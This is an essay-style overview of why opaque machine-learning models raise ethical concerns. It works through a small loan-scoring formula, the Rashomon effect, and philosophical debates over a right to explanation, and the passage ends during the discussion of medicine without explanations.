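# Opaque machine-learning systems as an ethical problem, and explainable AI as a response

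## What makes a machine-learning model opaque

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. A developer gives a computer a large collection of past cases instead of writing rules, and a procedure searches the cases for patterns that help predict how a new case will turn out. Banks use the resulting programs, called models, to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job applicants, and courts in several US states use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that someone with a stake in the output cannot find out how or why the model produced it. That person may be the decision subject (the person whom the decision concerns), the bank employee who relies on the output, or the engineer who built the system. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that responds to opacity, partly by building models that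 people can understand and partly by devising methods to explain models that people cannot understand.

Older software raised the problem less often. In classical programming, as Walmsley explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020), people write the rules and the computer applies them to data, so somebody once understood each rule well enough to write it. In machine learning, people supply the data and the computer derives the rules, often from patterns that nobody had noticed before.

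### From past loans to a decision

Suppose a bank keeps records of its past borrowers, listing some features of each borrower and whether they repaid the loan. If the bank asked only three yes/no questions, there would be eight kinds of borrower, and a clerk could count how many of each kind repaid. With thirty questions there are more than a billion kinds, far more than the bank has borrowers, so counting no longer works. The bank needs a formula that can give a sensible answer for combinations it has never seen.

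A model is such a formula, with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. In a typical procedure, the computer starts from arbitrary values, calculates a score for every past borrower, and measures how far the scores are from what actually happened. This measure of error is called the loss. The computer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. The developers choose the general form of the model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not normally choose the final parameter values. Zednik (2019) identifies this as the root of the problem in *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

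Take an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. The bank records whether an applicant has a steady job (J), low debt (D) and a long credit history (H), writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training has produced this formula:

score = 0.40 + 0.10J + 0.20D + 0.10H + 0.10JD

The score estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The last term counts only when the applicant has both a steady job and low debt, so a steady job adds 0.10 for someone with high debt and 0.20 for someone with low debt. The bank approves every loan that scores 0.65 or more.

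| Steady job (J) | Low debt (D) | Long history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | approve |

One applicant has no steady job (J=0), high debt (D=0) and a long credit history (H=1). The score is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, and the bank refuses the loan.

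The bank chose the 0.65 threshold, presumably by weighing bad loans against lost business; the model did not learn it in training. A different bank could use the same scores and lend to different people. How a lender turns estimates into decisions can matter a good deal. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) describes a simulation of a cautious lender whose applicants all had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the statistical margin around its estimate stayed above 90 per cent. When non-white applicants made up less than 30 per cent of the simulated population, the lender refused them all because there were too few of them to give a narrow margin.

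This formula has five terms, while a real model may have millions. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, the parameters feed into one another through many layers instead of forming a single sum. The five-term formula stands in for these larger models. It has the same parts (features, learned numbers, an interaction and a threshold), and anyone can check what it does.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

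In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine-learning algorithms to three sources. Organisations conceal how their systems work. Most people lack the training to read code, even when they have access to it. The mathematics of a large model also poorly matches the way people reason, so even a trained reader learns little from it.

Secrecy is the most familiar of these. The company that owns COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, treats the calculation as a trade secret. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe a more basic kind of secrecy, in which people do not know that anyone is scoring them. They also give the usual reasons for withholding details, which are that the method has commercial value and that applicants who knew it might game it. The remedy is disclosure, to the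 public or at least to an auditor. Without disclosure, outsiders can sometimes still learn something about how a secret model works. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, used public criminal records from Broward County to build models that predict COMPAS scores, then calculated how much any reasonably accurate model of that kind could depend on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. The inference holds only if at least one of their accurate models depends on those features to the same degree as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can confirm.

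Lack of expertise calls for teaching, plain language, or an expert who can read the system on someone else's behalf. Goodman and Flaxman compared Burrell's three barriers with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law. They found that the law partly addresses the first two by requiring organisations to tell people, in intelligible form, about the processing of their data. They treated the third as a matter for the people who select and design algorithms. Selbst and Barocas make a similar distinction. They argue in effect that a loan officer's private rulebook is just as secret as a private model, and that tax law also needs specialists, so only the third barrier has much to do with machine learning as such.

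The loan example shows the difference. If the bank publishes its formula and threshold, the model is no longer secret, and the only skill needed to follow it is addition. The applicant can see that the job, debt and interaction terms are all zero, that 0.40 and 0.10 make 0.50, and that 0.50 is below 0.65. A patient reader of the table will also notice that the formula amounts to a simple rule: the bank lends to people with low debt who also have a steady job or a long credit history.

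Suppose the bank now asks twenty yes/no questions and uses a separate term for every combination of them. The formula then has 1,048,576 terms, which would take about twelve days to read at one per second. If the bank publishes the whole formula, an applicant who answers yes to ten of the questions can see that their score is the sum of 1,024 separate numbers. A computer can check the total at once, but the applicant still has no reason for the refusal that a person could keep in mind. This kind of opacity, called inscrutability, remains even after complete disclosure. To remove it, either the bank must use a simpler model or somebody must find a way to explain the complicated one.

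### Knowing how a process works

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations before machine learning became widespread. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being that person is. Humphreys was thinking of calculations too fast and intricate for any person or group to follow.

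On this definition, a model is opaque only relative to a person, so the same loan model can be clear to an engineer and opaque to an applicant. Humphreys did not spell out what makes an element relevant. Zednik argues that it must be something the person can cite to explain the output, so different people need to know about different elements. A bank teller has to know which details to type in and which number to pass on, while an engineer has to know about the quantities inside the system that turn those details into that number. For many other people, the parameters are the wrong elements to learn about. They can be wrong for the engineer too, because neural networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to individual weights. Zednik also takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given the available time, money and computing power. If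 that is right, better tools can reduce essential opacity, and much of explainable AI rests on the hope that they will.

Under Humphreys's definition, one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so a five-term formula with one missing coefficient falls into the same class as a network with a billion weights. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded notion fits the loan case better, since the step from five terms to a million is a matter of degree. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer another revision, which replaces the elements of the process with the steps of its justification. This matters for decision subjects because a person who asks a bank "why?" usually wants a good reason, which a list of causes may not contain.

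Papers differ on whether the opacity lies only in the finished model or also in how it came about. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the training procedure is perfectly transparent, since students in a first course write their own versions of it, but that nobody can survey the trained network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) disagrees in part. It separates "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished model, from "learning opacity", which concerns how the network arrived there, and it holds that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns. The two positions are compatible, because someone can know the procedure for adjusting the weights without being able to explain why millions of small adjustments produced this particular set of weights.

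Humphreys later introduced a separate term, "representational opacity", for deep neural networks. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the term covers both how the network builds its model and what the model contains, which may include quantities that mean nothing to experts in the field. The loan formula does not have this problem, because a bank clerk would recognise what J, D and H represent. Selbst and Barocas observe that most credit models still use features that experts chose by hand.

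### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that inspecting them is impractical. They identify four mathematical properties that make a model easier to follow. In a linear model, a given change in an input always produces the same change in the output. In a monotonic model, increasing an input never raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a low-dimensional model has few inputs. The loan score does well on most of these. It has three inputs, and no yes answer lowers it. The interaction term makes it slightly nonlinear, and the threshold introduces a jump, since a hundredth of a point can separate refusal from approval.

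All four properties make it easier to run the model in one's head. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls this simulatability, and Selbst and Barocas take it as a minimum standard of understanding, so that a model people can no longer simulate is inscrutable. They admit that the standard is limited, because it tests whether a person can work out what the model will do but doesn't address why the model should do it.

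Selbst and Barocas's other category, the nonintuitive model, shows this gap. If the bank replaced credit history in the formula with whether the applicant's phone was more than half charged when they applied, because that predicted repayment just as well, the arithmetic would be no harder. Anyone could still simulate the model, but there would be no sensible explanation for why a charged phone should count towards a loan. Selbst and Barocas deliberately chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because the problem is more that people have no intuitions to apply to such a rule than that it contradicts their expectations.

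Selbst and Barocas doubt that restricting the bank to real causes instead of mere correlations would help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be as complex and surprising as any correlation a computer finds in old records. They conclude that the two problems need different remedies: a usable description of the rules for an inscrutable model, and an explanation of why the rules are what they are for a nonintuitive one. That explanation may lie entirely outside the model, in the choices its developers made. The description has to come first, because nobody can judge whether a rule makes sense if they cannot understand it.

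### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

The field's terminology is inconsistent. Walmsley lists explainability, explicability, understandability, intelligibility and interpretability among the words that authors use for roughly the same concern as transparency. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of explanations and notes that other authors sometimes apply the word to systems. Selbst and Barocas complain that "opacity" is often used to mean simply secrecy, which obscures the distinction Burrell drew.

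Zednik distinguishes avoiding a black box from building one and then trying to explain it. Explainable AI covers both. A black box here is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose route from one to the other they cannot follow. An interpretable model is one simple enough in form that a person can read off how it reaches its output. The five-term loan formula is interpretable, and so is a model small enough to fit on an index card, as Rudin (2025) puts it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. A black box with a post hoc explanation may count as explainable, but it is still not interpretable, and whether the explanation is true of the model remains to be shown.

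### Opacity in the data

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, adds "deep" opacity, which has little to do with the size of a model. He distinguishes it from "shallow" opacity, where the people affected do not know what a system does but its operator could find out, and "standard" opacity, where the experts do not know either. These two correspond fairly closely to Burrell's first and third sources. Deep opacity arises when even the experts could not possibly know what a system might do, because nobody can predict what a dataset will reveal when it is analysed with future methods or combined with other data. Müller's main evidence is a series of databases that their owners released as anonymous, but whose records were later matched to named people.

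Deep opacity would affect the bank even if its model had only five terms. The formula is readable, but the borrower records behind it could reveal a great deal once somebody combined them with other data, such as phone records. A borrower who consents to the use of these records therefore cannot know what they are agreeing to. Müller grants that only data with no information in it could be provably safe, so nearly every useful dataset is deeply opaque. He also describes a partial remedy, differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a database's answers so that no present or future method can trace them back to an individual. This suggests that deep opacity is less absolute than his definition implies. Explaining a model does not remove deep opacity, because it is a privacy problem.

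### Many models for the same data

Even a reader who understands a model completely may not know why the bank uses that model. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that there are often a great many different formulas with about the same error on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give differing accounts of one encounter. Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Choose a class of models F, a reference model f_ref whose performance is acceptable, and a small margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε worse than that of the reference model:

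R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

L is the loss, Z is a case drawn at random from the population, and E is the average over all such cases. Informally, the Rashomon set is the set of models that fit the same data about equally well.

The bank's formula has company of this sort. Suppose the bank also knows whether each borrower pays the rent on time (P), and that P and D agree for nine borrowers in ten. Among the rest, suppose that those with only low debt and those with only punctual rent are equally numerous and repaid equally often, whatever their job and credit history. A second formula with P in place of D,

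score = 0.40 + 0.10J + 0.20P + 0.10H + 0.10JP

then has exactly the same error on past loans as the first. If the refused applicant has always paid the rent on time, this formula gives them 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the bank lends.

Such reversals can occur even in carefully engineered models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) that any model that makes some errors could in principle make the same number of errors about different people, and that ordinary choices in preparing data and training are enough to change who those people are. Rudin attributes the effect to noise, the part of an outcome that the available features cannot predict. Loan repayment involves a lot of noise because people lose jobs and fall ill.

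The share of people whose outcome depends on the choice of model varies widely. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared equally valid classifiers of medical images and found that conflicting predictions affected 1.2 per cent of samples in one pairing of task and network, which involved blood cells, and 50 per cent in another, which involved breast ultrasound. A large Rashomon set may still produce little disagreement, because its members can differ in form and give most people the same answer. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures separately how many near-optimal models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different features. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that researchers can list the whole set for a few simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees. For most others,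 they retrain the model many times with different starting values, settings or samples of data and compare the results, which reveals only part of the set.

The formula fully explains the applicant's 0.50, but it doesn't explain why the bank looked at debt when it could have looked at rent and been right just as often. The legal and computer-science scholars Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this problem a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats.

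## Why opacity can wrong people when no bias has been found

Much of the public worry about automated decisions concerns bias, which opacity can hide. Several philosophers think opacity can also wrong people when an audit has found that a model treats everyone alike. A hypothetical audit illustrates their reasoning.

Suppose an auditor examines a bank's lending model. The auditor uses other lenders' records to identify 1,000 women and 1,000 men who applied to the bank and would have repaid. The bank refused 80 people in each group, a wrongful refusal rate of 8 per cent for both, so the auditor correctly reports no disparity. But 160 people who should have had a loan still did not get one.

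None of the 160 applicants refused by mistake can tell that the bank was wrong about them. If the bank also refused 400 applicants who would have defaulted, all 560 received the same letter. A refused applicant who had read the whole audit would know only that the letter had a two in seven chance of being a mistake.

An audit also finds only the disparities it tests for. Suppose that 100 people in each group had moved house in the past year, and that the bank wrongly refused 64 of those 100 and 16 of the other 900. The wrongful refusal rate is then 64 per cent for recent movers and less than 2 per cent for everyone else, but it is still 8 per cent for both women and men. An auditor who compared movers with non-movers would see the problem, but nobody can check every subgroup. With twenty yes/no features, each of which a subgroup may require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion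 possible subgroups, and the data cover only 2,000 people.

Every lender makes mistakes, and a bank that turned down 160 good customers after looking carefully at each may not have wronged any of them. Philosophers who think that opacity wrongs people therefore look for a wrong beyond the mistake itself. They disagree about what that wrong is, and so about which kind of explanation would remedy it.

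### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that scored teachers so that the city could identify weak ones and consider dismissing them. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could defend judging its staff by a score that nobody could explain. Her objection would apply even if IMPACT were unbiased, because dismissed teachers still could not find out the reasons for their scores.

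Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares this case to Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Josef K. is arrested, and killed a year later, without ever learning the charge or the rules of the process, so he could not have deliberately obeyed the law or shown that he was innocent. Vredenburgh argues that he lacks informed self-advocacy, a cluster of three abilities. Representation is having one's interests and values taken into account, for instance when an institution writes its rules. Agency is being able to plan around those rules, which includes recourse, the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances. Accountability is being able to challenge mistakes and unfairness, which includes contestability, the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Agency depends on accountability, because working for years towards a qualification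 makes little sense if the people who award it can misapply their own rules and nobody can correct them.

Vredenburgh borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. It has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

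1. Hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid are fair and legitimate only if those people can engage in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque rules and opaque models threaten that ability.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

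Private companies can fall under the first premise too, if they distribute something that people can hardly do without.

The argument requires two kinds of explanation, both of which must state the relevant rule. A normative explanation also gives the main reasons for the rule. The bank might say that it lends to people with low debt and either a steady job or a long credit history, because borrowers who already owe a lot miss payments more often. People need this explanation to object to the rule or to its application. A causal explanation states the rule and what people can generally do to satisfy it, such as paying down debt before applying. It is based on what generally makes people likely to repay, so it does not have to trace the calculation behind one applicant's score.

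Software alone cannot supply normative explanations. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations (2025)* concludes that the output of explainable-AI methods is better understood as causal explanation, since a black-box model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs to give as reasons. Vredenburgh can accept this, because she asks for the institution's reasons. With some models, however, the institution could say very little. For example, a bank that counted a charged phone in an applicant's favour could justify this only by saying that the rule had worked in the past.

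The third premise is the most open to challenge, because evidence of unfairness is often easier to get than an explanation and sometimes serves the same purpose. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although nobody had explained the rejections.

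Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer turned her down because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score relevant. This is a good reply, but it shows that such people need a lawyer as clearly as it shows that they need an explanation.

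Vredenburgh in effect agrees. She wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates along with the explanations. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions in a pilot programme, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. Free experts are also her best answer to Grote and Paulo (2025), who hold that laypeople cannot use the explanations. Their objection is strongest against an institution that posts its rules and leaves people to manage alone. An advocate who saw many refusals could notice that the bank kept turning away people who had just moved, which no single applicant could discover. But a right that includes an advocate costs more, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend. Vredenburgh thinks the cost stays tolerable because advocates mostly need to know how the institution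 works in general.

For the same reason, she asks only for high-level descriptions of the rules. Her example is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for detecting overpaid welfare, which spread each person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, the system would assign them 1,000 dollars every fortnight. They would then appear to have claimed benefits while earning. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without details of how the system had handled their own case.

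Robodebt's flaw could be explained in one sentence, but not every model's flaws can be. When a model is inscrutable, Vredenburgh relies partly on techniques that build a simpler model to imitate it, though she concedes that a simplified account can mislead people. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. She accepts more abstract explanations for benefits such as a single job among many.

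Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases. One of their targets is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. They argue that the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what matters. At the bank, an explanation might be superfluous if a loan officer reviewed every refusal, since many of the 160 might then get their loans without one. Such a review could well correct errors better than an explanation would, but it would not help people to plan or to influence the rules, so it does not answer much of Vredenburgh's case.

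Karlan and Kugelberg allow that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. It is hard to establish how common these cases are because the people affected, like the 160, do not know that they have anything to report. In response to the objection that explanations are impossible to obtain, Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. Whether a particular applicant can get one still depends on the model and the method used to explain it.

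Other critics think that decision-makers do owe people something but look for a different basis. Dishaw (2025) holds that self-advocacy alone cannot ground the right. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, appeal instead to duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they act on it. They argue that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and that this counts heavily against using opaque ones. On this view, a bank that relies on a score without being able to tell whether it rests on anything relevant to the applicant has arguably already failed to consider her when it makes the decision. A letter of explanation sent afterwards would not change that, so the bank's own staff would be the people who most need to understand the model.

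Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose replacing transparency with "algorithmic justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this better serves fairness and people's ability to contest decisions and plan. Justifiability resembles Vredenburgh's normative explanation, but a case for a decision's correctness need not mention the rule that produced it. The 160 were refused in error, so there is no true account of why the refusal was correct, but knowing the rule that led to the error could help them.

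### Autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines an algorithm called GOV-1 that meets nearly every demand other than transparency. It screens all applications for government jobs and picks suitable candidates more reliably than any team of humans or any rival program. Applicants can ask for a different system to consider their case, the government answers for mistakes, and people trust GOV-1. It needs only an accurately completed questionnaire, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether it was foolish to give up a role in the student union for an extra mathematics credit.

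Vaassen's reasoning can be set out in four steps.

1. Autonomy includes the ability to shape one's life through deliberate action, according to one's own goals.
2. When a decision is life-changing, this ability depends on knowing what affects the outcome.
3. An opaque system keeps that knowledge from people.
4. Opacity can therefore undermine autonomy even if the system is reliable, fair and open to challenge.

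The third step is true almost by definition. Vaassen calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. For him, a factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor, while the other causes stay the same, would change the outcome or its probability. For example, poor references explain a rejection if better references alone would have improved the candidate's chances.

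The argument therefore calls for causal explanations that people can have before they apply, and only for those worth acting on. Telling a candidate that node 64879508 in a network had switched on would be true but useless. Telling them that a Twitter name without numerals improves the chances of one narrow class of applicants by 0.02 per cent would be nearly as useless. Candidates would benefit much more from knowing that almost nobody without a degree gets in. Testers can find robust patterns like this by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, without seeing the model's internal workings.

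Vaassen describes several drawbacks of disclosing such information. If GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs and students find out, some will join only for the credit, and membership will become a less reliable sign of the skills it used to indicate. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, publishing the fact mainly helps those who can pay. He concludes that transparency has instrumental value and that institutions should sometimes accept less of it for the sake of other goods.

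The second step is open to doubt. People plan their lives around many outcomes they cannot predict, such as whether a publisher will take their novel, and few would say that a publisher with unpredictable tastes violates a writer's autonomy. Much of GOV-1's power over the student comes from its monopoly. If fifty employers used fifty different systems, the opacity of any one system would matter far less. Vredenburgh similarly concedes that if the government required banks to use several scoring models, credit applicants would have a weaker claim to personalised explanations of any one model.

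In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham also start from autonomy and argue that respecting it means giving people certain information, partly because people need to interpret their own situation as well as act on it. Someone who is refused a loan and never intends to apply for another may still want to know whether the refusal reflected her finances or a clerical error.

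### Consent

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, try to derive a right to explanation from organisations' common practice of asking people for consent before processing their personal data. People always consent to an act under some description of it. With machine learning, that description is bound to be incomplete, because the company does not yet know what patterns its model will find or how it will later use the data. Kim and Routledge argue that consent on such terms remains incomplete without an assurance of trust, and that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps in a unique way to provide that assurance. They conclude that a right to explanation after the fact helps to complete the consent.

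Kim and Routledge compare consent given to a company with consent in medicine. A patient who lets a surgeon remove tissue cannot then give informed consent to research nobody has thought of yet, so she should be able to refuse it later. When a company asks for consent, it invites people to trust it on matters neither side can foresee, much as someone who makes a promise does.

Two rights follow, the first of which is a right to a remedial explanation. People whom a company has harmed or wronged have this right because they need to know what happened before anyone can apologise or put it right. In 2019 David Hansson received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her an explanation of what the system weighs in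 general and which features counted in her case.

Everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation, whether or not they have been harmed, because trust that was reasonable last year may not be reasonable now. This right would help the 160 refused borrowers more than a right to a remedy, because they cannot claim a remedy for a wrong they know nothing about. They could still ask for an update and might discover the mistake.

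The weakest part of the argument is its claim that nothing else can do what explanation does. Kim and Routledge describe readiness to explain as a fitting sign of commitment, "although perhaps not exhaustive", and a tough independent inspector or a guarantee of compensation might reassure people just as well. They also accept that the right to explanation loses much of its basis where an institution does not need consent. A court does not ask a defendant's permission before sentencing, and a school district can presumably evaluate its teachers whether they agree or not. Consent matters most for online services that people are free to leave, where Vredenburgh's argument is least useful because it was built for institutions that people cannot avoid.

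### Governing power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, shifts the focus from the person a decision affects to the public. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. People who use this power to settle, implement and enforce an institution's norms govern those subject to the norms. Software can concentrate such power. Before COMPAS, no individual could influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

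The argument has three premises.

1. When the stakes are high, governing power is permissible only if the powerful follow proper procedures and have the authority to act.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that they do.
3. The community can determine this only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions.

It follows that those who govern through opaque systems owe explanations to the political community. Lazar calls the second premise the publicity requirement, and the argument depends on it. He imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables. A computer selects them at random and notifies them in private, and the town keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up someone else's litter. Nobody can establish whether the stranger is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to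 give the constables any authority. A sceptic could answer that the constables have authority but cannot prove it. Lazar also gives two other reasons for the premise. People cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot tell whether the officials have kept to them, and he thinks people do not stand in equal relations with officials if they cannot tell whether the officials treat them as equals.

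The explanation he wants is mostly about the whole decision system. It should show which rules the system applies, what data it uses and whether it treats like cases alike. It should also show whether the engineers chose arbitrarily among equally good models, and who authorised the people who made these choices. Officials need not explain every decision if they could do so when asked, and most of the account requires no detailed knowledge of the model's internals. A welfare agency clearly governs people, but it is doubtful whether a single bank does so by choosing its customers.

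This approach also changes which decisions need explaining. *Algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, 2024) examines the common claim that people have a right to explanation for high-stakes decisions but not for low-stakes ones. For Lazar, small stakes can add up. Whether a platform promotes a particular post may matter little to one person, but its policy on promoting posts can alter a whole country's public debate.

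Some object that the public needs only a justification for a decision, not an explanation. Lazar replies that a good justification does not show how officials reached the decision or whether they were entitled to make it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification. This point also responds to Muralidharan and Savulescu.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue against several proposed rights, including a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire system, which comes close to what Lazar wants. They object that defenders of this right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy. A government that limits a pollutant may rely on models that few voters could follow, and most people accept this if the agency has published its reasons and the courts can review them. The comparison is an objection to the view that citizens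 must understand the model itself, but it has much less force against Lazar, whose requirements are close to what a well-run environmental agency already does.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk extends the democratic case by arguing that disclosing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result both leave the public dependent on AI experts and officials. She proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise those in power.

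### Human decisions

Human institutions can be opaque too, like the court in *The Trial*. Vredenburgh thinks that bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way as algorithms, and Vaassen points out that a hiring committee may mark down foreign-sounding names without any member realizing it. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) defend what they call the "symmetry thesis", which holds that machine decisions provide no special reason for a right to explanation. On their view, if people have the right at all, they have it whenever choices they do not understand seriously affect their capacity to deliberate about their lives, whoever or whatever makes those choices.

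Sceptics argue that it is unfair to demand to see a model's workings when nobody inspects a judge's brain before accepting a verdict. Vaassen replies that people expect only coarse explanations from a committee, such as weak references or too little experience, and that similarly coarse explanations would do for machines. Lazar similarly replies that officials can state the procedure and the evidence without analysing their private motives.

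Holding people and models to the same standard of explanation makes the standard easier for models to meet and extends it to far more decisions. If a landlord who uses scoring software owes a rejected tenant an explanation, so does a landlord who goes by instinct, and some readers will take that as a reason to doubt the right to an explanation. Explanations can still be more urgent for models. A loan officer with an odd prejudice against people who have just moved affects only the applicants that officer handles, while a model with the same quirk affects every applicant at every branch.

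### If every decision were correct

Suppose the bank no longer makes its 160 mistakes and refuses only people who would have defaulted. Vaassen's argument still holds, because correctly refused applicants need to know what to change as much as anyone else does. Vredenburgh's argument holds in part, because people may still want to change the rule or meet it, although they have no mistakes to challenge. But they do not know that the record is perfect, and someone planning years ahead needs some assurance that errors would be discovered. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish the instrumental value of contesting a decision, which is that it corrects errors, from an intrinsic value connected with dignity. In a court that never erred, contesting a decision would have only the intrinsic value.

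Kim and Routledge's remedial right would largely lapse, because only people whom a company has harmed or wronged hold it, but their updating right would remain. On a natural reading, duties of consideration would remain too. A teacher who graded essays by throwing them down the stairs would have failed in a duty to the students even if every grade happened to be right. Lazar's argument would be unaffected. He thinks that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. In another of his examples, someone who makes every decision by horoscope and does well by luck is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

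The refusals in this example are correct only in the sense that the applicants would have defaulted. An accurate prediction does not settle whether the bank should refuse people on that ground, or at what level of risk. An applicant could accept all of the bank's forecasts and still object to its rule, but only if she knew what the rule was.

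## Whether an accurate model still needs explaining

Some philosophers think critics of opacity have the wrong priorities. If tests show that an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than any person or simpler model, an institution that rejects it will make more mistakes, and those mistakes will harm other people. On this view, people should ask for evidence that a model works, and an explanation is desirable but not essential.

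### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Explanations have sometimes done more harm than ignorance. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

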